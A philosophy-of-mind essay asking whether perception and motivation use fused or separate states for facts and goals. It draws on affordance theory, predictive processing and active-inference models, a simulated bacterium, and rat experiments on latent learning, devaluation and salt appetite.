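These experiments support Gibson's claim that people perceive their surroundings on the scale of their own possible actions. They don't show that the percept also directs action. Warren's participants looked at steps and used what they saw to answer a question rather than to climb them. A system that stored facts and goals separately would give the same answers if it recorded the height of a step in leg lengths. The doorway results suggest that judgement and movement can differ. Someone with shoulders 45 centimetres wide would judge that she could pass through a 55-centimetre gap without turning, but would turn her shoulders when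 she walked through it. She may only be allowing for the way people sway as they walk, but the judgement alone wouldn't predict the turn.

### Possibilities and instructions

Gibson remarked that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob, and that these affordances are all consistent with one another. They are consistent as possibilities but would conflict as instructions, since nobody can throw a stone and leave it holding down papers. Gibson didn't say that affordances are instructions. Elsewhere he held that an animal's needs start its actions and also determine which affordances it notices.

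Millikan argues that perceived affordances are nonetheless fused states. A person perceiving a room represents how things are arranged, which is descriptive. They also represent ways of moving through the room, things they can grasp and the angles from which to grasp them. Millikan counts this as directive, because there would be no reason to represent what an animal can do unless it sometimes did it. She compares this to desires, which are useful only because they occasionally help bring about what is desired.

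The cliff edge is a difficult case for this argument. It affords falling, and representing that possibility is useful to an animal because it then stays away, even if no animal ever falls. Millikan could answer that the representation's directive content is "keep back". That seems right, but then something besides the possibility itself has to determine whether the animal should pursue it or avoid it.

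Ordinary walls also pose a problem for Millikan's view that perceiving an affordance both describes and directs. A woman who passes a hundred climbable walls on her way to work and climbs none of them hasn't failed to do anything. Millikan can reply that most desires also go unsatisfied, but someone with an unsatisfied desire still wants something, and the woman needn't want anything from the walls.

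Millikan's argument is more convincing as an account of how people move than of what makes them start moving. She stresses that, once an action is under way, differences in what an animal perceives lead directly to differences in how it moves. A woman going upstairs lifts her foot higher for a higher step, without inferring that she should from a belief about the step and a desire to clear it. But her perception of the step could direct the details of the climb even if something else made her start climbing.

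### Being drawn to act

Another answer is that some affordances also draw people to act. A phone affords throwing across the room, but hardly anyone notices this. When it rings, however, its owner feels drawn to pick it up. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of affordance a "solicitation".

In *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (2014), Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein use "landscape" to mean all the affordances that a way of life and its skills make available. Only the few that matter to a particular person at a particular moment solicit her, or invite her to act. An empty chair in a waiting room may invite a tired patient to sit but not a nurse hurrying past, although both could sit in it.

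Dreyfus took much of his account from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that a picture in a gallery has a best distance for viewing. A visitor who stands too close feels a slight tension and steps back until it goes away, without making a plan. Her state is directive by the test of direction of fit, because she removes the mismatch by moving. Such a state can also be wrong about the world, as when a realistic painting of a doorway draws someone towards a solid wall. Solicitations are therefore better candidates for fused states than affordances.

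But how drawn the patient feels to the chair depends on her condition, while whether she can sit in it doesn't. After a rest she no longer feels drawn to it, though it looks just as easy to sit on. Her tiredness has changed and her perception of the chair's shape has not, so the two can vary separately. The experience of being drawn to a chair may be a single state, but the system that produces it could still keep facts and needs apart.

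The goal test could help settle this. When the desert animal first needs salt, an inherited response to the sight or smell of salt might be enough to draw it to a patch it had always ignored. But if the salt is out of sight behind the rock, nothing the animal can see will draw it there. It needs some record of where the salt is, and the theory of solicitations doesn't explain how an animal keeps one.

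Dreyfus relied mainly on what skilled action feels like, which is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. Neuroscientists have looked for a mechanism in brain activity that prepares several possible actions at once.

### Nanay's division

In *Between Perception and Action*, the philosopher Bence Nanay (2013) accepts inner representations but doesn't include instructions in them. To pick up a cup, a person has to represent its location to know which way to reach, its size to open her hand by the right amount, and its weight to lift with the right force. Nanay calls the properties that someone must represent to perform an action "action-properties", and the states that attribute them to objects "pragmatic representations". People are usually unaware of having these representations. He doesn't think all perception is like this. For example, someone admiring the view from a bench may have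 no urge to do anything.

Nanay rejects Millikan's and Clark's view that such states have both directions of fit. He divides the mental state behind an action into a component that represents the world and a component that moves the person to act. Pragmatic representations belong to the first, so they only have to match the world. If one represents a cup as heavier than it is, the hand will jerk upwards, but the representation doesn't move the person to pick up the cup. This accounts for Gibson's stone, whose size and weight can guide many different actions without prompting any of them.

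Nanay still has to show that pragmatic representations are perceptual, rather than later states that the brain derives from perception. He uses a demonstration in which people throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first but succeed with practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. Nanay argues that during this relearning they consciously see the basket in the same place and believe the same things about it, yet the state guiding their throws improves. If that state were a product of perception and belief, it should have stayed the same. His opponents could say that some other unconscious state changed, but he sees no reason to add one. He concludes that the guiding state is itself an unconscious perception of where the basket is.

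Another explanation is that practice changed the link between the basket's represented location and the movement of the arm. A thrower could have represented the location correctly from the start and still have had to relearn how to throw to it. In that case, practice corrected a skill rather than a description. We can't tell from the demonstration which happened.

Nanay has a better argument from illusions. A poker chip surrounded by smaller chips looks larger than an identical chip surrounded by larger ones, but Aglioti and colleagues (1995) found that the illusion hardly affected how wide people opened their fingers to pick it up. Critics replied that the tasks differed, because people compared two chips when judging size but reached for only one. Nanay acknowledges the criticism and points to similar findings with other illusions. If those findings hold up, they are good evidence that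 the description guiding the hand isn't always the one a person would report.

He says little about the component that moves people to act, partly because the question involves free will. This leaves a gap in his account, because his pragmatic representations are free of instructions only if the moving component is separate. It probably is for a woman looking at a cup, who can see exactly how to pick it up without doing so. It is less obvious for Millikan's chick, because if the hen's call always sets the chick running, there may be no separate component.

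### Doing without representations

Anthony Chemero, in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009), follows Gibson in explaining perception and action without the inner representations that Millikan and Nanay both assume. Some of Gibson's followers, such as Michael Turvey, think of affordances as dispositions of objects, like the solubility of sugar. Chemero thinks they are relations between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. He explains behaviour using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change together over time.

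Lee's work on braking shows how such an explanation could go. Suppose a car is D metres from a wall and moving at speed v, so that the time to contact at that speed, τ, is D/v. As the car slows at a steady rate a, τ changes at a rate of aD/v² − 1. The car needs v²/2a metres to stop, so it will stop in time if aD/v² is at least ½. The driver is therefore safe as long as τ falls by no more than half a second per second. She can brake harder when it falls faster than this and ease off when it falls more slowly. Braking changes the car's speed and therefore how fast the wall expands in her view, which in turn affects how hard she brakes.

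The equations describe this whole loop. In its strongest form, Chemero's argument is that once they predict what the driver does, saying that some state in her head represents the wall adds nothing. He doesn't have to prove that the state can't be described that way. Gallagher's objection depended on what counts as a representation, but Chemero's would still apply under a very generous definition.

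The argument against representations is strongest when the wall is in view. Nanay doubts that anyone can explain much about the mind without representations, and behavior directed at absent things is the obvious difficulty. Toto turned towards places it couldn't sense, and people arrange their week around a train that leaves on Thursday. Chemero can say that past experience changes how a system behaves without leaving a representation behind. But Toto's routes worked because its map matched the building, and someone who accepts this but still won't call the map a representation is mostly objecting to the word.

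If Chemero is right, nothing inside an animal describes or directs, so no single state can do both, and the questions about fused content and fused vehicles no longer arise. The question of fusion in use remains, because the goal test and the fact test concern behaviour and don't depend on representations. In Chemero's terms, the goal test is whether a new need can change what an animal does in a familiar place. If the desert animal walks straight to salt that it can neither see nor smell, Chemero will have to explain how it knew the way.

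## Predictive processing: one kind of state for belief and desire

Chemero tries to explain behaviour without any inner model, whereas predictive processing explains nearly everything by one. It holds that the brain predicts the signals it is about to receive and reduces the error of its predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed much of the mathematics. Several proponents, including Andy Clark, have concluded that a desire is a kind of prediction. If so, fused states are not just relics of simpler animals, because the same kind of state would both represent how things are and move a person to act. Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, notes that Clark compares high-level predictions to Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

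### Predicting where the hand is

According to the theory, the brain's model has many levels. Each level predicts activity in the level below, and the lowest predicts the signals from the senses. When a prediction is wrong, the difference (the prediction error) passes back up. The brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction, as in perception, or by moving the body until the signals match the prediction. The form of the theory that gives action this role is called active inference.

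How far a prediction gives way depends on precision, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or to evidence. Formally, precision is the inverse of variance, so a source whose readings scatter widely has low precision. Suppose the brain predicts that the hand is at position 10, with precision 4, while the senses report that it is at 0, with precision 1. The best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

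(4 × 10 + 1 × 0) / (4 + 1) = 8

This estimate minimizes the total weighted error. For an estimate x, the error is 4(x − 10)² + (x − 0)², which is 80 when x is 8 and 85 when x is 7 or 9. No estimate can bring the error to zero, because the prediction differs from the sensory input.

Moving the hand can eliminate the error. When the hand reaches 5, the sensed position is 5, the estimate rises to 9 and the error falls to 20. When it reaches 10, no error is left. On this account, the brain predicts the sensations that the arm would produce if the hand were already at 10, and reflexes contract the muscles until those sensations arrive. The brain doesn't need a separate kind of signal to command the muscles.

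Now suppose that 8 is the only number the system has for the hand's position. It is a poor record, since the hand is at 0, and a poor target, since the hand should end up at 10. Changing the precisions improves the number for one use only by making it worse for the other. If the prediction has a precision of 99 and the senses have a precision of 1, the estimate is 9.9, which is close to the target but far from where the hand is. If the precisions are reversed, the estimate is 0.1, which is close to where the hand is but would produce almost no movement. A system with separate numbers for where the hand is (0) and where it should be (10) can find the movement it needs by subtraction.

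A predictive system contains the prediction of 10 and the sensory report of 0 as well as the estimate. A defender could let one of these record the hand's position and another set the target. That would work, but the system would then have a descriptive state and a directive state, alike only in being numbers with weights attached.

### Desires as predictions

In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark argues that desires and motivations are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which are positioned to bring about actions. On this view, a woman who wants coffee in some sense predicts that she is already drinking it. The prediction is false, and she removes the error by making it true. The more precise the prediction, the more strongly it moves her. Yon, Heyes and Press oppose this view in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. They illustrate it with a hungry rat that presses a lever because it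 expects to press it, and expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later. They also quote a paper by Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark that denies any essential difference between desires and predictions.

Friston's argument starts from what it takes for an organism to stay alive. An animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and so on within certain limits, which means avoiding conditions that are rare for animals of its kind. The surprise of an observation o is −ln P(o), where P(o) is its probability according to the animal's model. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6. Calculating surprise directly is usually impossible, because it would involve every hidden state of the world that might have caused the observation. An animal can instead reduce a quantity called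 variational free energy, which Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, define in a form equivalent to this:

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

Here s stands for the hidden causes of the observation, Q(s) is the animal's guess about them, P(s | o) is the guess it would make if it reasoned perfectly from o, and E is an average over Q. The first part measures how far the guess falls short of the perfect one. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Better perception can reduce the first part to zero but can't affect the second part, surprise, because the observation has already arrived. To lower its surprise, the animal has to act to get different observations. In the hand example, surprise corresponds to the error that no estimate could remove.

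This elegantly puts perception and action under one principle. Some proponents think it leaves a "desert landscape", a mind with predictions but no goals or rewards as such. Friston has sometimes endorsed that conclusion, while Clark resisted it in 2013. But the principle covers anything that persists, so it may not reveal much about mechanism. If it means only that such systems behave as if they were minimising free energy, an animal could satisfy it by having ordinary beliefs and desires.

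If Clark is right, mental states are fused in content and in vehicle, though not necessarily in use, because a prediction in a model with many levels can affect many other predictions. For example, the woman who predicts drinking coffee may also predict that she will sleep badly.

### The dark room

If the brain only minimises prediction error, people should look for a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing would be easier to predict. Critics have raised this objection for years, and the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived it in 2020.

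The usual reply is that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an animal's states are in general from how unpredictable they are given the animal's own model. A person's model includes having enough food and water, so as she grows hungry in the dark room, her condition becomes increasingly surprising in the technical sense, even if the darkness never changes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat, which has a different model, might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

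Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answered Sun and Firestone by appealing to optimism, arguing that people leave the dark room because they expect to find information and other useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* accepts the usual reply, that creatures act on expectations about their characteristic states, but rejects the appeal to optimism. A creature that sought out dark rooms would also be acting on such an expectation, and nobody would call that optimistic.

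The usual reply explains why people leave, but it doesn't show that a belief is what moves them. A prisoner who has spent a month in a dark cell may correctly predict that tomorrow will be dark too, yet want to get out as much as she did on the first day. If her desire is an expectation of daylight, it has persisted despite thirty days of contrary evidence and alongside her accurate prediction of darkness. The two states differ even if both are called predictions.

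### Klein's dilemma

The philosopher Colin Klein developed this difficulty into a dilemma, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain with an example in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. Suppose a person's drinking depends on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To make her drink, the prediction has to withstand the evidence that she is thirsty and isn't drinking. Otherwise her brain could remove the prediction error by concluding that she is someone who goes thirsty. But if she then learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction ought to change, and it can't if it is immune to evidence.

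Her brain could add an exception for contaminated water, but it would then need others for water that belongs to someone else, water she is saving for the journey, and so on without end. The ordinary rules for revising beliefs couldn't decide when an exception applies either, because by those rules a long thirst would also count against the prediction. Klein thinks a theory with separate desires handles the case much more easily. On that theory, the woman keeps her other beliefs and comes to prefer bottled drinks.

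The water example is weaker than it looks, because a defender of predictive processing can say that the woman has a fixed, high-level prediction of being healthy and not thirsty, and a revisable one about what tap water will do for her. The news changes only the second. Klein's dilemma is more troubling when what people want for its own sake changes, as when someone loses her taste for coffee without learning anything new about it. Even the reply about tap water divides the woman's predictions into those that evidence can change and those it can't, which is close to a division between goals and facts.

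*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) collects several other replies. One is that evolution has given animals "first priors", innate expectations of being in the bodily states typical of their kind, which make actions leading to those states likely. Another treats precision as the strength of a desire. Precision can vary with circumstances, so a prediction might have high precision when the animal has to act and low precision when it has something to learn. Krupnik gives a central role in this to feelings, which register how the body is faring and can raise or lower the animal's confidence in what it is doing.

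This makes the theory more flexible, but something has to set the precision correctly. Junker and colleagues object that if the person raises it when she wants to act, the explanation has reintroduced desire. If feelings set it, as Krupnik proposes, the explanation is less circular. But if those feelings signal how well things are going for the body, they seem to represent value, whatever else they predict.

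Junker and colleagues also raise the old problem of the donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay. If two predictions have the same precision, they ask, what makes the animal choose? This seems a much weaker objection. Two equally strong desires would create the same problem, and a little random noise in the donkey's brain would break the tie on either theory. They say that appealing to noise denies that there are real ties, but a theory of choice may not have to allow for perfect ones.

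### Watching a movement while making it

Yon and colleagues object that the brain must give less weight to signals that the hand isn't at the mug yet, or they would override the prediction that it is. Proponents of active inference accept that the brain does this and call it sensory attenuation. In Krupnik's example of raising a leg, the feeling of the leg still on the ground would interfere with the prediction that lifts it, so the brain briefly gives that feeling less weight.

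People can nonetheless watch their movements as they make them and correct a reach when something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues argue that one state can't represent both the hand hanging at the person's side and the goal of having it on the mug. In these models, giving more precision to the prediction that drives the arm leaves less for the evidence about where the arm is.

A knock to the arm doesn't settle the matter, because the system can correct for it without an accurate estimate of the hand's position. Suppose the hand has reached 5 when someone pushes it back to 3. The prediction is still 10, so the gap between prediction and sensation grows from 5 to 7, and the reflexes can pull harder. Now suppose there is also a jug at position 6. To steer round it, the person needs to know that her hand hasn't passed it yet. With the precisions used earlier, the system's estimate is (40 + 3)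 / 5 = 8.6, which puts the hand past the jug. Lowering the precision of the senses would make the estimate worse.

A defender could reply that another level of the model tracks where the hand is. Yon and colleagues wouldn't disagree, because they accept that some levels may not separate the two kinds of information and object only to a theory in which no level does. They also mention addiction, in which people can feel driven to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy.

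### Scoring possible actions

Junker and colleagues think that both sides have overlooked a split within the theory. In the models they call "optimistic", the agent expects to be in conditions that suit it and acts to make this true. They cite a 2009 simulation in which Friston and his co-workers first showed an agent the correct sequence of movements without letting it act. Once it could act, it reproduced the observations it had learned to expect, so it had in effect learned the solution as a forecast. The objections above apply to optimistic models.

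In 2015 Friston and colleagues introduced a different kind, in which the agent compares policies before it acts. A policy here is a possible course of action, and the agent scores each one by its expected free energy, roughly the free energy it can expect if it follows that policy. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, break this down into two parts. For a policy π, the formula is approximately:

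G(π) ≈ −E[ln Q(x | o, π) − ln Q(x | π)] − E[ln P(o)]

In this formula, o is a future observation, x is whatever the agent is uncertain about, and E is an average over what the agent expects to happen if it follows π. The first part contains the information the agent expects to gain, which is the difference between its beliefs about x with and without the observation. The second part, −E[ln P(o)], represents the agent's preferences, with P(o) high for observations it prefers, whether or not they are common in its environment. Both parts have a minus sign, so a policy gets a lower score if the agent expects it to bring information or preferred outcomes. The probability of choosing a policy is proportional to e^(−G), so the agent is more likely to choose policies with low scores.

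The desert animal at the rock knows for certain that there is water to the left and salt to the right, so neither direction offers new information. It needs salt, and its preferences are 0.9 for tasting salt and 0.1 for tasting water. Turning right scores −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and turning left scores −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The formula then gives it a 90 per cent chance of turning right. If it becomes thirsty and the preferences swap, it will probably turn left, even though its knowledge of the place hasn't changed. An animal built like this would therefore pass the goal test. If it weren't sure that the salt was still there, the information term would also give it a reason to go and look.

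Junker and colleagues divide the formula differently, into "ambiguity" and "risk", with the agent's preferences in the risk part, but their main argument is about how the standard models store information. One table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state of the surroundings. Another, B, gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each policy. A third, C, contains the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers seeing red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue, which changes A. Nothing it sees changes C, so it still prefers red.

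They call preferences desire-like because the agent uses them as the standard for choosing what to do and doesn't revise them along with its beliefs about the world. Such an agent can believe it is in one state and want to be in another. That makes it "Humean", after the philosopher David Hume, who held that belief alone never moves anyone to act.

In a 2022 textbook, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describe the same preferences as beliefs, saying that the agent has a prior belief that it will realise them. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this field means only a probability distribution, which could be descriptive or directive depending on how the system uses it. They seem right, because when the world is blue and table C favours red, the agent looks for red and doesn't revise the table, which is how Anscombe's shopper treats his list. The separation between preferences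 and descriptions isn't just a matter of interpretation. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), a technical paper outside the argument about Hume, defines an active inference agent by listing its preferred distribution and its model of the environment as separate components.

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston argue that perception and action can't be separated in active inference, because estimating the state of the world is just one step in selecting a policy. That could be true of every animal and still not be evidence against separating facts from goals. A driver may read a map only to choose a road, but the map doesn't have to mark her destination.

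### Learning what to prefer

Storing beliefs and preferences in separate tables achieves little if the same evidence changes both in the same way. In 2021, Noor Sajid and colleagues built agents that learn their preferences much as they learn about their surroundings, by counting what they observe. The more often such an agent encounters something, the more it comes to prefer it. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent eating in a village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, begins to favour it, and ends up eating it for the rest of its life. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge a similar flaw in their simulations, where agents that ran into obstacles more often than they reached the goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

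People can dislike a food after one bite, and they can go on disliking something they encounter every day. Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need their own way of learning, one that responds to value rather than frequency. Most models of this kind don't specify how that learning works, so how the brain acquires new desires is still unexplained. The models do show that predictive processing can accommodate separate desires, but this means giving up the claim that made the theory so striking, that a single kind of state does everything.

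Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer reached a similar view in 2022. They identified terms in the expected free energy formula that play the part of desires, and argued that even an organism that obeys Friston's principle can have desires in the everyday sense. They wanted to show that the mathematics agrees with how people ordinarily explain behaviour. Junker and colleagues focus more on theories of action and on how values change, so they also require a separate learning rule. Krupnik cites Smith and colleagues' work for nearly the opposite purpose. It includes a simulated agent whose strength of desire depends on a precision setting, which Krupnik takes as evidence that desire fits within prediction and that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary. But if the precision setting determines only how strongly the agent pursues its preferences, the preferences themselves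 must come from somewhere else.

Fused states may survive in the simpler parts of the system. Krupnik distinguishes reflexive active inference, in which a prediction leads straight to movement, from active inference that involves planning. A bacterium's receptors act so directly on the machinery that moves it that it can't delay its response. A honeybee can, since it watches another bee's dance to the end before flying off. What the bee learns from the dance is therefore decoupled from immediate movement, but being able to wait doesn't mean the bee can use the location for a second purpose.

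### A simulated bacterium

An agent's goals can shape its picture of the world even if it stores the two separately, because it learns from its actions, and its actions depend on its goals. Tschantz and colleagues studied this effect in a simulation of how *E. coli* bacteria find food. They chose the behaviour because it is simple, and don't claim that real bacteria work like their model.

The agent lives on a surface with a chemical source. At each step it senses only whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing. It can then run, which moves it one unit forward, or tumble, which turns it to a random new direction. It prefers to sense a rising concentration. It starts with random beliefs about what running and tumbling do, and must learn from experience how likely each action is to leave it facing up or down the chemical gradient.

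While learning, the agents chose their actions in one of four ways. Some sought only their preferred observations, some sought only information, some acted at random, and some used expected free energy, which combines the goal with information. Tschantz and colleagues then placed each agent 400 units from the source and gave it 1,000 steps to get closer. The agents did not learn during this test, and all of them chose actions by expected free energy, so any differences came from the models they had already learned. The results were averages over 300 models for each method and length of training.

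Agents that pursued both the goal and information needed the least training to finish near the source. Those that pursued only the goal hardly improved, however long they trained. Tschantz and colleagues measured the accuracy of each agent's model by comparing it with one trained on unlimited data about every action in every situation. They also tested how well each agent predicted the results of its own chosen actions.

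| What the agent sought while learning | Accuracy overall | Accuracy about its own chosen actions | Models that failed to approach the source after 4,000 steps of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Lowest | Highest | 36% |
| Goal and information | Second lowest | Second highest | None |
| Information only | Highest, level with random | Lowest | None |
| Nothing (random actions) | Highest, level with information only | Second lowest | None |

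So the models that best supported the behaviour were not generally accurate. An agent with a goal spends most of its time running up the slope, so it learns little about what happens otherwise. The agents that pursued both the goal and information learned more than any others about running up the slope, and much less about everything else. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preference, so that agents sought falling concentrations, the agents learned mostly about running down.

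Pursuing only the goal could also trap an agent. Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed models and found that it wrongly predicted that tumbling was the better way to stay on a rising slope. The agent therefore never ran, so it never discovered its mistake. Training for 10,000 steps instead of 4,000 did not change the results. But when they made a similarly mistaken agent also seek information, it had little left to learn from tumbling after about 900 steps. It then tried running, found that this kept it on the rising slope, and continued to run.

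Tschantz and colleagues conclude that their agents succeed partly because the agents' models misrepresent the world. They mean, first, that the models are accurate only about what matters to the agent, which the results support. They also mean that the agent falsely believes it will usually sense rising concentrations. But this expectation is the agent's preference, so it is a misrepresentation only if a preference is a belief. In the simulation, the preference has its own set of numbers, which stay the same while the agent learns what its actions do. By the argument of Junker and colleagues, the preference is therefore something the agent wants rather than something it believes.

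The results for random and information-seeking agents also provide a version of the goal test. These agents learned without pursuing the source, then used what they had learned to reach it when given that goal. They could do this because their knowledge of running and tumbling wasn't tied to any goal. However, the simulation is tiny. The agent looks only one step ahead, and its model covers only two actions and two conditions. With so few possibilities, agents learned as well by acting at random as by seeking information, but in a larger version, the information-seeking agents learned considerably more accurate models.

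Tschantz and colleagues suggest that a fuller model might help when a new task needs different movements, and that a narrower one might be enough when the old movements still work. They didn't train an agent to climb the slope and then give it the goal of going down. An agent trained only to climb would probably be like the desert animal that takes fifteen evenings to find the salt. It could adopt the new goal at once, but it would have to learn many of the facts that its old goal had given it no reason to notice.

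## The opposing case: flexible behaviour needs facts and goals kept apart

An agent that learns only what its present goal requires knows little that it can use when the goal changes. Animals often learn more than that. Rats can learn a maze before there is any food in it, and they can be attracted to a cue that has always repelled them as soon as their bodies need what it predicts. Results like these are the best evidence that some animals store facts and goals separately.

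Millikan can accept them, since she grants that storing facts and goals for later use takes more advanced abilities than the chick's. The dispute is therefore over which animals have these abilities and how much of their behaviour depends on them.

### Decoupled representations

The philosopher Kim Sterelny describes the steps between a simple response and a belief in his book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). He begins with what he calls detection systems, which connect a cue in the surroundings directly to a response, as Spurrett explains in *The Natural History of Desire*. For example, a cockroach runs when hair cells on its head detect a gust of air. Enough of these gusts come from predators to make the response worthwhile.

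One improvement is to use several cues for the same condition, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. A cockroach with this ability might run from a gust only if a shadow came with it. Another is response breadth, which means being able to respond to one condition in more than one way. Decoupled representations go further than both, because they aren't tied to any particular behaviour. An animal that knows where a stream is can go there to drink, cool off or escape a fire, and can avoid it when crocodiles are about. Sterelny thinks selection can favour such representations where animals can't directly detect the things that matter to them.

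He makes a similar case for preferences. A drive can respond to a simple pattern of sensations, such as those from an empty stomach, but no single pattern signals that a monkey's social status has risen. To pursue status, the monkey has to represent how it stands with many other monkeys, and the appropriate action changes from one encounter to the next.

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, applies the idea of decoupling from behaviour to directive states in general. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but Ward thinks the cell only triggers the contraction and doesn't represent a command to contract. On her view, a directive state counts as a representation if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours when conditions vary. So an animal could have a decoupled fact without a decoupled goal, or the other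 way round, and an experiment may be evidence for only one of them.

### A maze with nothing at the end

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists explained learning as the strengthening of connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that links incoming signals to outgoing ones. The psychologist Edward Tolman mocked the theory for implying that a rat in a maze responds "helplessly" to one stimulus after another. In this report's terms, such a connection is fused in use, because the rat treats a junction in the maze only as a prompt to turn left.

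Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known evidence against this theory in 1930. They ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 T-shaped units. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. The second group improved a little even without food. The third group, as Ormrod (2008) recounts, soon caught up with the rats that had always found food, and then did better than them. The third group must have learned a good deal about the maze during the ten days before food appeared.

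This is closer to the fact test than to the goal test, because the rats were hungry from the start and their need never changed. They learned that there was food at the end and combined this new fact with what they already knew about the way there. The rats couldn't have been following the smell of the food, because the first group had the same smell to follow from the first day and still took many days to learn the route.

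However, reaching the end of the maze may have been rewarding even without food, if only because the experimenter then took the rat out. The third group could have learned habits of turning the right way and followed them half-heartedly until food gave them a reason to hurry. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the common claims that these experiments prove learning needs no reward and that only a map in the head can explain the results. An experimenter could test whether the rats had a map or only habits by blocking the usual route once they had found the food, because a map might help them find another way round and habits wouldn't.

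The third group also did better than the first, which is odd. Perhaps rats that wander without a goal learn more of the maze, just as the simulated bacteria that explored at random ended up with more accurate models. Or perhaps an unexpected meal makes a rat run harder.

### Food that has lost its value

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a more direct way to change what a rat wants. They trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them averse to the food. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less.

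This is evidence of separation only if no food arrives during the test. Otherwise each press would produce something unpleasant, and the rat could learn from that not to press. To stop pressing without that feedback, the rat has to combine two things it learned at different times, that pressing produces this food and that this food is no longer good. Yon and colleagues cite later work by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine for the view that such actions depend on separate links, one from the action to its outcome and another from the outcome to its value.

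So the rats pass at least half of the goal test. Losing a goal is easier than gaining one, because an animal that no longer wants a food only has to stop working for it. Devaluation also doesn't change what the lever does, so it doesn't test whether the rats could pursue the same food in a new way.

Rats with much more training fail the same test. They keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want, which psychologists call a habit. The lever now triggers the press, much as a stimulus would in Tolman's switchboard.

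Fused states may have come first in evolution, but in these rats they develop later, through practice. The rat first presses the lever because of what pressing brings, and with enough practice the sight of the lever alone makes it press. The same animal can therefore keep facts and goals apart in one task but not in another, or at one stage of training but not later.

### A lever that predicts salt

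The strictest version of the goal test gives an animal a need it has never had. Salt suits this test because laboratory rats normally get enough in their food never to have lacked it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) delivered liquids through tubes into the mouths of 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, and then the rat received a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before a sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to do anything to receive the liquids.

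The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected them with drugs that make the body lose sodium and produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day the salt lever came out again, this time without any solution. The rats went to it at its first appearance, and sniffed, nibbled and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. All of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

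None of the rats had ever tasted this solution as anything but disgusting. They did not taste it again until later that day, when they licked their lips and paws as rats do for something pleasant. Five days after the test, when their sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

A rat with a fused state for the lever would have stored something like "bad thing coming, keep away", and would have needed new experience to change it. The psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a cue's attraction depends on the body's present condition as well as on past learning. As *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains, he was extending to cues what was already known about rewards, such as that food is more pleasant to someone who is hungry. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a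 paper from 2009, expresses the idea mathematically. Leaving out rewards expected further in the future, one form of its equation is:

V = r + ln κ

Here V is how attractive the cue is now, r is the value the animal learned for what the cue predicts, and κ reflects the state of its body and brain. When the animal is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and ln κ is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose r is −2 for the salt lever. If salt deprivation raises κ to 20, V becomes about +1 and the rat approaches. The lever changes from repulsive to attractive when κ passes 7.4.

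But if the rat stored only the number −2, it couldn't know which cues to apply the new κ to. A lever for something bitter might also have a value of −2, and needing salt shouldn't make that lever attractive. So the rat must also remember that this lever predicts a salty taste. Robinson and Berridge also conclude that the rats used a memory of the taste itself, separate from any memory of how good or bad it was. A lever for another unpleasant taste would have been a useful check, but the rats' response to the third lever didn't change, so it's unlikely that salt-deprived rats simply nibble any lever that appears.

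This result clearly passes the goal test. The lever neither smelled nor tasted of salt, so an inherited response to salt itself can't explain the result. Robinson and Berridge also mention earlier reports that when rats become short of sodium, they immediately return to a place where they had previously received salt, which is nearly what the desert animal had to do.

The rats' flexibility still had limits. Nibbling the lever brought them no salt, so they weren't doing it as a means of getting salt. One could say that rats inherit two responses to saltiness, avoiding it when they have enough salt and approaching it when they don't, and that through learning, the lever had come to stand in for the taste. The responses would then be ready-made, though the learned fact would still be separate from either one.

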